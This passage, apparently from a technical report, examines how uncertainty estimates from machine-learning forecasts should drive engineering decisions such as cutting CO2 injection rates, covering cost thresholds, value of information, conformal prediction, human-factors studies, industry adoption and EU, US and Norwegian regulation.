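The forecast is 27 MPa in every row, but the better choice switches at a standard deviation of about 1.46 MPa.

In practice, cutting the rate reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. If a lower rate brings the forecast peak down to 25 MPa and the standard deviation stays at 2, there is still a 0.6% chance of passing the limit. The operator should then compare the 2 million with the 6.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which is worth 6.1 million. This comparison requires a probability for each candidate rate, which Menke and colleagues want operators to record whenever new monitoring data arrive.

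A proposed trigger also implies a cost ratio *C*/*L*. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) gives the example of triggering maintenance when an engine has a 5% chance of failing within ten flights. That trigger suits an airline for which a failure costs 20 times as much as planned maintenance. If a failure costs 100 times as much, the airline should act at 1%.

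### Error bars of the wrong width

If the true standard deviation is 2 MPa but the network estimates 1 MPa, the operator continues and pays 6.7 million on average instead of 2 million, so the underestimate wastes 4.7 million per decision. If the true standard deviation is 1 MPa but the network estimates 2 MPa, the operator cuts unnecessarily and wastes 1.9 million.

Error bars that are too wide can be a more expensive mistake than ones that are too narrow. If cutting cost 6 million, the threshold would be 6%, and the narrow error bar would waste only 0.7 million while the wide one would waste 5.9 million. An error in width costs nothing if it doesn't change the decision. In the original example, a network that gives an error bar of 1.5 MPa when it should be 2 MPa is badly calibrated, but the operator still cuts.

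Needless caution is also harder to detect, because an operator who cuts the rate never learns whether the pressure would have passed 30 MPa without the cut.

### Why a 90% interval is a poor guide to a 2% risk

With a standard deviation of 1.7 MPa, the operator should cut even though the whole 90% interval lies below 30 MPa. A symmetric 90% interval leaves a 5% chance of a value above its upper end, and this decision depends on whether the chance of exceeding 30 MPa is more than 2%.

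Knowing that an interval has the correct coverage may not be enough to make the decision. Suppose a 90% interval runs from 25 to 29 MPa. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of passing 30 MPa is 0.7%, and the operator should continue. If they follow a curve with heavier tails (Student's t with two degrees of freedom), the chance is 2.4%, and the operator should cut. A conformal guarantee of 90% coverage constrains this chance even less, because all the misses could fall above the interval.

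The operator needs an upper bound that the pressure exceeds only 2% of the time. Conformal prediction can supply one, but it needs at least 49 calibration cases. As with leak forecasts, a record without failures is only weak evidence that the bound is reliable. Even if the real chance of exceeding the bound were 6.7%, there would be a 25% chance that 20 forecasts in a row would hold.

### What a measurement is worth

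The *value of information* is the expected cost of deciding now minus the expected cost of deciding after a measurement. With a standard deviation of 2 MPa, an operator who decides now cuts and pays 2 million. An operator who knew the true peak would cut only in the 6.7% of cases that need it, at an average cost of 0.13 million. Perfect knowledge is worth the difference, 1.87 million, which is the most any survey could be worth.

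The value of perfect knowledge peaks where the two actions have the same expected cost. With a standard deviation of 1 MPa, perfect knowledge is worth only 0.13 million because it would almost never change the decision. It is worth less at 3 MPa than at 2 MPa because it would more often confirm that the cut is necessary.

Real surveys are imperfect. Suppose one gives an alarm in 90% of the cases where the pressure would exceed 30 MPa, and a false alarm in 10% of the others.

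1. The chance of an alarm is 0.9 × 6.7% + 0.1 × 93.3%, or 15.3%. The operator then cuts, at an average cost of 0.307 million over all cases.
2. After an all-clear, the chance of passing the limit is 0.8%, which is below 2%, so the operator continues. The missed cases cost 0.668 million on average.
3. The total is 0.975 million instead of 2 million, so the survey is worth 1.025 million.

If the survey caught only 60% of the dangerous cases, the chance of danger after an all-clear would be 3.1%. The operator would still cut whatever the result, so the survey would be worth nothing.

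Menke and colleagues recommend ranking measurements in this way, by how much each is expected to improve the decision, minus its price. Simpler rules can waste money. The turbofan study also suggests an extra inspection whenever the uncertainty exceeds 15% of the predicted remaining life. An engine with a predicted 100 flights left and a standard deviation of 20 would qualify, although its chance of failing within ten flights is about three in a million. An inspection might help the airline decide when to order parts, but it would not change the decision about flying the engine tomorrow.

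*Optimizing Carbon Storage Operations for Long-Term Safety* (2023) applied the idea to a simulated carbon storage site, using a planning program to choose where to drill injection wells. Of the observation strategies it compared, making a seismic observation before drilling each well gave the safest plans and the highest return. Each simulated observation was a blurred copy of the true carbon dioxide map. Real surveys are more ambiguous, so they would probably be less valuable.

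The amount people will pay for a forecast can differ from its calculated value. *Willingness-to-pay for a probabilistic flood forecast* collected 129 worksheets from a game in which players could buy forecasts. How much players valued a forecast depended on how good they thought their earlier forecasts and decisions had been.

### When the probabilities themselves are doubtful

The operator may know only that the standard deviation is between 1 and 2 MPa. The operator can then use a *worst-case* rule, which picks the action with the lowest maximum expected cost. Continuing has an expected cost of up to 6.7 million and cutting costs 2 million, so the operator cuts.

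Another rule is to minimise the largest *regret*, the extra cost compared with the action that would have been best. In this example both rules lead to a cut, but they would disagree if cutting cost 5 million. Under the worst-case rule the engineer would still cut, since 5 million is less than 6.7 million. Under the regret rule the engineer would continue, because cutting could waste 4.9 million if the standard deviation is really 1, while continuing could waste only 1.7 million if it is 2. A regulator who cares mainly about the caprock might prefer the worst-case rule, and a company that pays for unused capacity might prefer the regret rule.

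When the data hardly constrain the probabilities, Menke and colleagues advise a test that doesn't use them. The analyst lists the plausible scenarios and checks whether the proposed action is acceptable in all of them.

### Prediction sets for a risk-averse operator

A person who minimises average cost, given calibrated probabilities, does best by acting as though those probabilities were true. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, study someone with a different aim. This person wants the best result that can be promised with probability 1 − α, which financiers call the *value at risk*. Kiyani and colleagues prove that such a person loses nothing by working from a prediction set instead of the full probabilities, provided that the set suits the decision. The best rule for using a set is

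$$a(x) = \arg\max_{a}\ \min_{y \in C(x)} u(a,y)$$

where *C(x)* is the set and *u(a,y)* is the benefit of action *a* if the outcome is *y*. For each action, the operator finds the worst outcome in the set, then picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the pressure example, this means cutting if the set includes any pressure above 30 MPa and continuing otherwise.

The shape of the prediction set can change the decision. With a standard deviation of 1.4 MPa, the chance of passing 30 MPa is 1.6%. A symmetric 98% interval reaches 30.3 MPa, so the operator would cut. A one-sided 98% set, which leaves the whole 2% above its upper limit, ends at 29.9 MPa, so the operator would continue. Kiyani and colleagues' method, *Risk-Averse Calibration*, builds such sets from a model's predicted probabilities and the benefits of each action. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendation data,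 it gave higher benefits at every chosen risk level than conformal sets built by other methods. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, adds that any set with guaranteed coverage gives a valid promise under this rule, though a poorly chosen set promises less.

The risk-averse rule can be less cautious than minimising average cost. With a standard deviation of 1.7 MPa, for example, the chance of fracture is 3.9%, so continuing has a better than 95% chance of costing nothing. At α = 5%, the rule therefore favours continuing, at an average cost of 3.9 million instead of 2 million. It would do so even if a fracture cost 10 billion, because value at risk ignores the size of losses in the worst 5% of cases. An operator with these costs should set α no higher than 2%.

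The guarantee also holds only on average over cases, as with ordinary conformal prediction, and it requires exchangeable data. Risk-Averse Calibration gives some inputs less coverage than others to raise the average benefit, so a difficult site may get less protection than α implies. Kiyani and colleagues note that their theory extends to guarantees for groups chosen in advance. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) aims to provide a guarantee for each action, which would limit how often "continue" turns out badly.

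*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) uses the same sets with a different rule, scoring actions by a worst-case risk that depends on α as well as on the set. This can make a large difference to an operator who minimises expected cost. If a 90% interval lies entirely below 30 MPa, the remaining 10% of outcomes could all lie above 30 MPa. Continuing could then cost 10 million on average, so an operator who assumes the worst case would cut.

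A follow-up by Kiyani and others, *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025), shows that a person who minimises average cost can act on a forecast as stated if it passes *m* calibration tests, where *m* is the number of available actions. The operator here has two actions, so the average stated chance of exceeding the limit must match the observed frequency among forecasts that lead to "continue", and also among those that lead to "cut". This is a much weaker requirement than calibration at every probability. The second test would need simulations, because after a cut the operator can't observe what would have happened at the higher rate.

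### When the model abstains

When a model abstains by returning an infinite interval, the operator must still act, so the cost of abstaining is the cost of that action. Under the rule of Kiyani and colleagues, the operator cuts and pays 2 million, because an infinite interval includes pressures above 30 MPa. In the engineering tests where the training data lacked the new conditions, weighted conformal prediction abstained on 85% of cases. At that rate, cutting after every abstention costs 170 million over 100 decisions. Cutting every time without a model costs 200 million, so the model can save at most 30 million.

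Menke and colleagues ask developers to specify in advance who may override a model and what happens when it abstains. They suggest falling back on a trusted simulator or a default envelope, a conservative range of operating conditions agreed beforehand.

The pressure example shows how to choose between them. Suppose that without the network the operator expects 27 MPa with a standard deviation of 2 MPa, and that the simulator predicts the peak with an independent error of 1 MPa. Combining the two reduces the standard deviation to 0.89 MPa, and the operator should cut when the combined forecast exceeds 28.2 MPa. This happens 26% of the time, so cuts cost 0.52 million on average, and exceedances that the forecast misses add another 0.13 million. The simulator is therefore the better fallback if the run and the delay together cost less than about 1.35 million. If the simulator's error is 2 MPa,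 that figure falls to about 0.8 million.

The error estimate has to include how much the simulator differs from the real rock. At Pohang, a simulator that left out the fault would have been no safer as a fallback than a network that left it out. If the main worry is an unmapped structure, a conservative limit protects better than a second forecast from the same geological model.

### Scoring models by the decisions they lead to

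The usual scores for a prediction leave out the cost of acting on it. Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues (2023), in *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance*, score predictors of engine life by the maintenance bill that results:

$$M = \frac{R - R_{perfect}}{R_{perfect}}$$

*R* is the average maintenance cost per flight when an airline follows the predictor, and *R_perfect* is what that average would be if the airline replaced every engine at the last opportunity before failure. A score of zero is ideal. Four predictors were trained on 80 simulated engines and tested on 20, with a chance to replace an engine every ten flights.

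When a failure cost ten times as much as a planned replacement, the best predictor, a neural network, scored 1.6%. The same network scored 4.8% with a different replacement rule. No engine failed under either rule, but the second rule replaced 13 of the 20 engines ten flights earlier. The score therefore depends on both the predictor and the rule. Kamariotis and colleagues warn that it also has a large sampling error with only 20 engines.

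Their results also show the danger of correcting a biased probability by moving the threshold. The simple rule is to replace an engine when its chance of failing within ten flights reaches the ratio of replacement cost to failure cost. The predictors overstated that chance, so higher thresholds worked better. When a failure cost 100 times as much as a replacement, the rule's threshold was 1%, but the best threshold for the network on the training engines was 85%. At 90%, two of the 80 engines failed, raising the total cost from 80 times the cost of a replacement to 278 times. Recalibrating the probabilities first would be safer than operating so close to that jump.

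Menke and colleagues propose a benchmark for injection limits at storage sites. Participants would receive a reference project's operating data up to some date, then state the highest steady injection rate that keeps the pressure near a fault below a limit, with 95% confidence, over the next period. Organisers would score breaches of the limit against withheld data, and also the regret from unnecessarily low rates. The benchmark has no results yet.

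Suppose the pressure starts at 18 MPa, and two networks both forecast that it will rise by 9 MPa for each million tonnes injected per year. The standard deviation is 1 MPa for network A's forecast and 2 MPa for network B's, whatever the injection rate. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that the pressure will stay below 30 MPa could inject up to 1.15 million tonnes a year based on network A, but only 0.97 million based on network B.

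| True rise per million tonnes a year | Highest safe rate (million tonnes a year) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MPa | 1.20 | Safe, gives up 0.05 | Safe, gives up 0.23 |
| 11 MPa | 1.09 | Breaches the limit by 0.7 MPa | Safe, gives up 0.12 |

The networks make identical forecasts, so comparing their average errors could not distinguish them. The benchmark could, but its ranking would depend on how many tonnes of lost storage count as much as one breach, which Menke and colleagues do not specify. The 95% level rests on a similar assumption. It accepts a 5% chance of a breach, which is too high for an operator whose losses justify acting at a 2% chance.

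### Do people decide better when they see the uncertainty?

The clearest gain comes from a flood game in *Do probabilistic forecasts lead to better decisions?* (Ramos, van Andel and Pappenberger, 2013), in which attendees at a conference session managed a gate protecting a town. Opening the gate cost 2,000 tokens and a flood with it closed cost 7,000, so opening it minimized expected loss when the probability of a flood was above 29%. The 98 players first saw six forecasts with error bands and flood probabilities. The majority opened the gate for the two forecasts above the threshold (48% and 53%) and kept it closed for the other four (10% to 24%), as the expected-loss rule recommends.

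The players then played the same six cases in a different order, mostly without the uncertainty information. For a case with a 10% chance of flooding, 83% opened the gate, compared with 6% in the first round. Over the whole game, 72 players finished with less money than in the first round, 14 with more and 12 with the same. The average loss was 3,000 tokens from a purse of 30,000.

The design probably exaggerates the benefit. Everyone played with the uncertainty information first, and the second game opened with a flood, which may have made players more cautious. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The players had also chosen to attend a session on probabilistic forecasting.

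A study of well design found less benefit from showing uncertainty. *Algorithmes de visualisation des incertitudes en géomodélisation sur GPU* (Viard, 2010) describes a test in which 123 participants, nearly all geology students, judged the worst pressure that a new injection well might meet. One group saw a map of average pressure, another saw that map beside a map of uncertainty, and a third saw both on one map. Seeing the uncertainty changed which of two wells people considered more dangerous, but the worst pressures there were almost equal (10.50 and 10.42 bars), so neither answer was much better. When participants ranked five wells, the group that saw only average pressure came closest to the correct order, followed by the group with the combined map and then the group with separate maps.

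The difference from the flood game may come from what people saw. The flood players received the probability of the event that would cost them money, while the students had to combine an average and a percentage spread in their heads, at five locations. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), some practitioners confused the prediction interval with the forecast, and only five of 44 coded comments on the uncertainty display were positive. For the pressure decision, an engineer would have less to work out from "6.7% chance of passing 30 MPa, act above 2%" than from a shaded band.

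In a randomised trial outside engineering, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) found that people were more accurate with conformal sets, which grow when the model is unsure, than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) cautions against generalising from any single experiment to other people and tasks.

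Even with good displays, people may not use the numbers consistently. In *An interactive sequential-decision benchmark from geosteering*, Alyaev, Bratvold and colleagues (2020) had geoscientists steer a simulated well through layers of sand and shale. The software showed participants 120 possible versions of the geology, updated these as they drilled, and let them check the range of values for any planned path. An algorithm with the same information chose each step by its average value over the 120 versions. It outscored 28 of the 29 people whose results counted, and the one who beat it overall did so because of a near-perfect first round. Participants weren't told that the second and third rounds were identical, and only two steered almost the same path in both.

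In a survey after the contest, the 21 respondents rated the two displays of uncertainty lowest for usefulness. Some players said the contest had made them take more risks than they would on a real well, and Alyaev and colleagues draw no conclusions about real operations. Everyone in the contest saw the uncertainty, so the results can't show whether seeing it helped. A direct test would randomly assign working engineers to forecasts that do or don't give the chance of crossing a limit, and score their choices by cost.

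## Does missing uncertainty keep these models out of use?

Companies may adopt networks without tested error bars, or avoid them for unrelated reasons. The title of the paper by Menke and colleagues claims that machine learning cannot decarbonise the subsurface until someone can audit it. That claim is too strong for the energy industry as a whole, because oil companies already use AI to plan wells, schedule maintenance and find faults, and researchers rarely check the calibration of the seismic models. The claim is more plausible for decisions that nobody can check before acting on them, such as how fast to inject at a storage site.

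### The checklist and the audit trail

Menke and colleagues start from how many people depend on a forecast. At a carbon dioxide store, the forecast can inform the permit application, the monitoring plan, the investment decision and, much later, the transfer of liability for the site. Regulators, insurers and the public rely on the model throughout, although they did not build it and cannot inspect how it works. Because a store yields so few outcomes to check forecasts against, the evidence has to come from tests and records that exist before the decision.

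They propose a checklist of eight items. The table applies it to the network that forecasts pressure below a caprock.

| Item | What the operator would need for the pressure forecast |
|---|---|
| Decision variable | The highest injection rate, stated as the quantity to decide |
| Uncertainty | The share of held-out pressure readings inside the stated intervals, and any disagreement between interpreters |
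| Physical constraints | A check that mass balances, with an alarm when it does not |
| Validity domain | The depths, rock types and rates in the training data, and a warning when a site lies outside them |
| Stress tests | Results with a failed gauge, unfamiliar rock or a hidden fault |
| Provenance | The versions of data and model, and the people who approved them |
| Oversight and fallback | A named person who can overrule the model, and a safe default |
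| Link to action | A written rule that turns the forecast into a change of rate |

The provenance item needs the most detail, so they give an example of an *audit trail*, a record of one round of monitoring. In it, a new pressure series is higher than the range predicted by the operator's ensemble of earth models.

1. The operator archives the raw readings with the instrument settings and times.
2. An analyst logs every rejected reading, with the reason.
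3. The operator stores the existing ensemble, together with its predictions for the new data.
4. The team records the method, settings and software versions that it uses to update the ensemble.
5. The team compares the stored predictions with the new readings, using rank histograms and coverage, and flags an ensemble whose spread is too narrow.
6. The team recalculates the chance of passing the pressure limit at the nearest fault, and of the plume reaching an old well, at the current injection rate and at lower ones.
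7. The accountable engineer signs off the action and justifies any decision to overrule the model.

Because the operator stores the predictions before using the new data, nobody can adjust the forecast to fit the outcome. The record of settings would also show whether a team had left out the surrogate's own error, an omission that made the ranges too narrow in the carbon storage tests. Menke and colleagues extend the idea to language models that extract parameter values from old reports. Each value must link to its source passage, and a person must verify it.

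The paper argues for what companies should demand. It includes no survey of operators or count of deployments, so it does not show that missing uncertainty stops anyone from using these models. Calibrated uncertainty is also only part of the checklist. A model with perfect intervals could still fail because nobody can trace its training data or say who may overrule it.

### Fault detectors spread without calibrated scores

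Fault detection offers a partial test. Dou and colleagues reviewed work from 2015 to 2025 on four seismic tasks and concluded that it is the only one where networks have come close to stable use at scale. The other three were outlining bodies such as salt, mapping rock types by their seismic character, and estimating properties such as porosity. They credit the progress mainly to synthetic training data. FaultSeg3D, a 2019 detector, worked on several real surveys after training on only about 200 synthetic volumes. Its class-balanced training makes its raw scores too high, so accurate probabilities cannot explain its success.

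Interpreters were used to working this way before networks took over. The standard industry tools included coherence maps, which show how closely neighbouring seismic traces resemble one another. A sharp drop in coherence suggests a fault, but the value is not a probability. Networks gave interpreters a better and faster map of a familiar kind, which they could lay over the seismic image to look for a break in the layers.

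Nobody can check a porosity estimate by eye in the same way. The only direct test is a well, and Dou and colleagues report that models of rock properties usually apply only to the survey they were trained on. This is consistent with visual checking having substituted for calibrated uncertainty. But faults also have clearer labels than rock types, and artificial faults are easier to generate than realistic salt bodies. Because the four tasks differ in all these ways, we cannot tell which difference mattered. Visual checking can also fail, as the 412 interpretations of one seismic section showed, because a wrong fault will look right to someone with the wrong concept of the geology.

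Dou and colleagues do not expect fully automatic interpretation soon. They propose that networks draft the interpretation and experts spend their time where the uncertainty is highest. For this, the uncertainty scores only need to rank the results well. Suppose a network marks 1,000 fault segments, 100 of them wrongly, and a geologist has time to check 200. Checking at random would find about 20 errors, while checking the 200 least certain segments might find 70. Halving every score would not change which segments the geologist checks. Calibration matters when someone uses the scores in a calculation, such as the chance that a fault seals an underground store.

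### What auditors and companies report

The most direct evidence from operators comes from Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025) of Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, who drew on audits since 2018 and meetings with operators and suppliers. They found AI in corrosion inspection, crane operation, production optimisation, maintenance, well planning and drilling. Most of these systems advise an engineer. Some automated drilling systems take more direct control under human supervision, and examples that run without supervision are rare.

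Lootz and colleagues did not find that companies were waiting for better uncertainty estimates before using AI. Companies said they feared being left behind, and the chief executive of a major operator said the biggest risk with AI was not using it. Some developers and managers did not know that Norwegian rules require companies to qualify new technology before using it. Many said their systems would be safe because a person would step in when something went wrong. Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* disputes this, citing research that people monitoring automated systems lose track of the situation and trust the output too much. Havtil had received no reports of AI incidents, but the industry had no criteria for reporting them, so the lack of reports is weak evidence of safety.

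These findings suggest that companies use models before establishing how uncertain they are, which is a different problem from the one in the title of Menke and colleagues' paper. But the audits would miss a company that rejected a network because the network lacked a reliable error bar, since that company would have no system for Havtil to inspect.

Surveys also suggest adoption is moving quickly. In DNV's *AI spells opportunity and manageable risk for the oil and gas industry*, 47% of the professionals surveyed in early 2024 said their organisation would use AI in operations that year. That figure measures expectations and does not show whether the AI would choose a well location or sort maintenance reports. Havtil's *AI on the fast track* describes a DNV review that found rapid introduction of AI on the Norwegian shelf.

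Missing uncertainty may affect what companies use a network for more than whether they use one. In 2021, Oil IT Journal passed on advice to use black-box models where a wrong answer has minor consequences, such as surrogates in history matching or tools to "inspire and guide". An engineer who follows that advice doesn't need a calibrated interval for these uses, because a person or a simulator will catch most errors later, but wouldn't use the network to decide the injection rate.

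One vendor's account fits this pattern. GEO ExPro's *AI-driven integration for deeper subsurface insights* is by Earth Science Analytics, which sells interpretation software. It advertises fault and horizon interpretation (horizons are the boundaries between rock layers) 20 to 200 times faster than by hand, with a person checking the results. It describes better propagation of uncertainty from one step to the next as a possible benefit of future AI agents.

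Zanskar, a US geothermal explorer, has let AI guide where it drills. Its founders told Roberts (2026), in *Is there way more conventional geothermal than we thought?*, that they have drilled three sites, including a hot-water system in Nevada with no surface signs and no earlier exploration wells, and have signed a contract to supply 100 megawatts to Nevada's utility. These are a company's claims about its own product. Even if all three sites succeeded, a method that was right only half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of the same result. To test calibration, we would need the stated chance of success for every site drilled, including any that turned out cold.

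Zanskar's case shows that a company will sometimes act on a model whose reliability outsiders cannot judge. Its backers bear the loss if a well is cold, and drilling shows whether the prediction was right. A leak from a carbon dioxide store could harm people who had no say in the decision, and it might not appear for decades. Calibrated uncertainty is therefore more likely to be required before a model is used for storage than for exploration.

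### Transfer, data, software and liability

Poor transfer between surveys is a barrier even for users who ignore error bars. According to Dou and colleagues, most seismic models need further training on each new survey, and they work without it only in fairly stable settings such as shallow faults. In noisy data, automatic detectors can produce many false faults. Each survey then needs new labels from an expert, which takes some of the time the network was supposed to save.

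Closed data makes the problem harder to solve. Companies keep much of the best three-dimensional seismic data private, and developers of large pretrained models often do not disclose which surveys they used. A buyer who tests such a model on a well-known public survey cannot tell whether the model was trained on it. Menke and colleagues suggest that governments require data to be published after an embargo, or set up trusts that give controlled access.

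Closed data is also one reason calibrated uncertainty is missing. A 95% conformal guarantee requires 19 comparable surveys, which few groups outside the largest companies could assemble, and better statistical methods would not provide them.

Other complaints concern everyday work. Dou and colleagues write that interpreters spend much of their time moving data between programs and matching formats, on software that takes a long time to learn. An article in JPT, the petroleum engineers' magazine, adds that many research projects stop once a model performs well on stored data, with no plan for monitoring or retraining it, and that the tools often do not fit the way reservoir engineers and drilling supervisors work. In *Trust Issues* (2023), Lisa Helper, a geologist at the oil company Hilcorp Energy, describes two problems that calibrated intervals would not solve: operators struggle to put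 a value on the time that AI saves, and there is a worry that vendors might share a client's proprietary information.

Liability comes closer to supporting the claim that missing uncertainty keeps these models out of use. The *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (2026) reports that engineers want to know how much data went into a model, and how good and varied that data was. If a black-box system produces a design, it is unclear who signs it off. Small changes to an approved design may be easier to certify, which discourages the larger changes that AI could offer. An uncertainty interval would give the person who signs a figure to defend, but it would help only if they could also show where it came from.

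EAGE's *Beyond the Hype*, a panel announcement from a European society of geoscientists and engineers, lists failed pilots, distrust of data and resistance inside organisations as common obstacles to adoption. Such lists don't measure how much each obstacle matters, and they mostly include uncertainty under trust. A company could measure the effect of missing uncertainty estimates by giving similar teams the same network, some with tested uncertainty intervals and some without, and recording how often each team acts on the output.

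### What the rules require

Regulators could require calibrated uncertainty before a model is used, even where companies do not ask for it. The table separates rules that call for a numerical statement of uncertainty from those that call for other evidence.

| Rule or guidance | Numerical uncertainty | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive on carbon dioxide storage | Confidence limits for the parameters of the geological model | Monitoring, and comparison with predictions |
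| US reactor guidance on the boiling crisis | 95% probability at 95% confidence | Tests behind the prediction formula |
| US Class VI rules for storage wells | No set form | Monitoring, and a review of the model at least every five years |
| Norwegian rules on new offshore technology | No set form | Tests under representative conditions |
| European aviation guidance on machine learning | Bounds on performance with new data | Documented training, and monitoring of operating conditions |
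| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Overall accuracy only | Risk management, logs and human oversight |
| US AI Risk Management Framework | None (voluntary guidance) | Risk-management practices |

The 2009 EU storage directive comes closest to what Menke and colleagues want. Under its first annex, permit applicants must assess the uncertainty of each parameter in their geological model, using a range of scenarios and confidence limits, and of the model itself. That would apply equally to a porosity map from a neural network and one from a geologist. The annex does not set a coverage test, so an applicant could meet the requirement with confidence limits that nobody has compared with outcomes.

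Once injection begins, the operator must compare the store's behaviour with the predictions and correct the model if they differ significantly. An uncertainty estimate helps the operator judge whether a difference is significant. If the forecast was 27 MPa and the gauge reads 28.5 MPa, the difference is unremarkable if the forecast's standard deviation is 1 MPa. If it is 0.3 MPa, the reading is five standard deviations from the forecast, and the model is almost certainly wrong.

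The US rules for Class VI wells, which inject carbon dioxide for long-term storage, require applicants to consider how the quality of their data might affect their model's predictions. The rules don't specify how to express the effect, so a written discussion might be enough.

Nuclear regulation has the most demanding standard of these. In its long-standing review guidance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks reactor designers to show, with 95% confidence, that the hottest fuel rod has at least a 95% probability of avoiding the boiling crisis, the sudden loss of cooling that the critical heat flux networks predict. An engineer who makes no assumption about the shape of the errors and takes the largest test error as the limit needs 59 tests, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 5%. Conformal prediction needs only 19 for a 95% interval because, unlike the nuclear standard, it does not limit the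 chance of an unlucky calibration set. The tests must also represent the reactor, so 59 tests on single tubes would not justify using a network on rod bundles, where errors roughly doubled.

Norwegian petroleum rules have defined risk since 2015 as the consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty about them. As Lootz and colleagues explain, section 9 of the facilities regulations requires companies to set test criteria for new technology that represent the conditions of use. The section refers to DNV-RP-A203, a recommended practice that sorts technology by its level of uncertainty. That level applies to the technology as a whole, so a company could meet the requirements without giving an interval for any single prediction. Havtil, the regulator, wrote to the industry in May 2025 to confirm that its existing rules cover AI. Havtil is also responsible for carbon dioxide storage,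 according to Bergh (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety*.

### The EU AI Act and energy infrastructure

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply to energy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, rules for critical infrastructure now start on 2 December 2027, and rules for AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

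Even then, the Act may reach few of these models. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), an AI system for gas supply counts as high-risk only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and a member state has designated the operator as critical. The listed gas services include production, transmission and storage. The gas category excludes oil, and the list does not mention carbon dioxide storage.

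A designated natural gas store might use three networks. The first shuts off injection when it detects dangerous pressure, so it would probably count as high-risk, although an independent backup system would weigh against that. The second looks for the cheapest injection schedule, which the draft treats as optimisation. The third predicts when the pipelines will need maintenance, which the draft excludes because separate safety systems keep working. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page similarly excludes a network that forecasts electricity grid imbalances under human supervision, while acknowledging that the network's errors could affect the grid's stability.

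Lootz and colleagues had expected AI in offshore energy to count as high-risk, but much of it will not if the draft becomes final in its current form.

For systems that do qualify, the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires developers to declare the level of accuracy and how they measured it, but not to give an error bar for each prediction. A developer could declare a small average pressure error without mentioning that errors near faults are several times larger.

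Aviation rules put more weight on the development process. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to document how they prepared the data and trained the network, and to define and monitor the conditions in which it may operate. The agency also asks for bounds on how well performance will carry over to new data, but these describe the average case. Menke and colleagues recommend borrowing the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, from aviation and nuclear power. Many such arguments rely on failure statistics from large numbers of similar parts, and no two storage sites are that similar.
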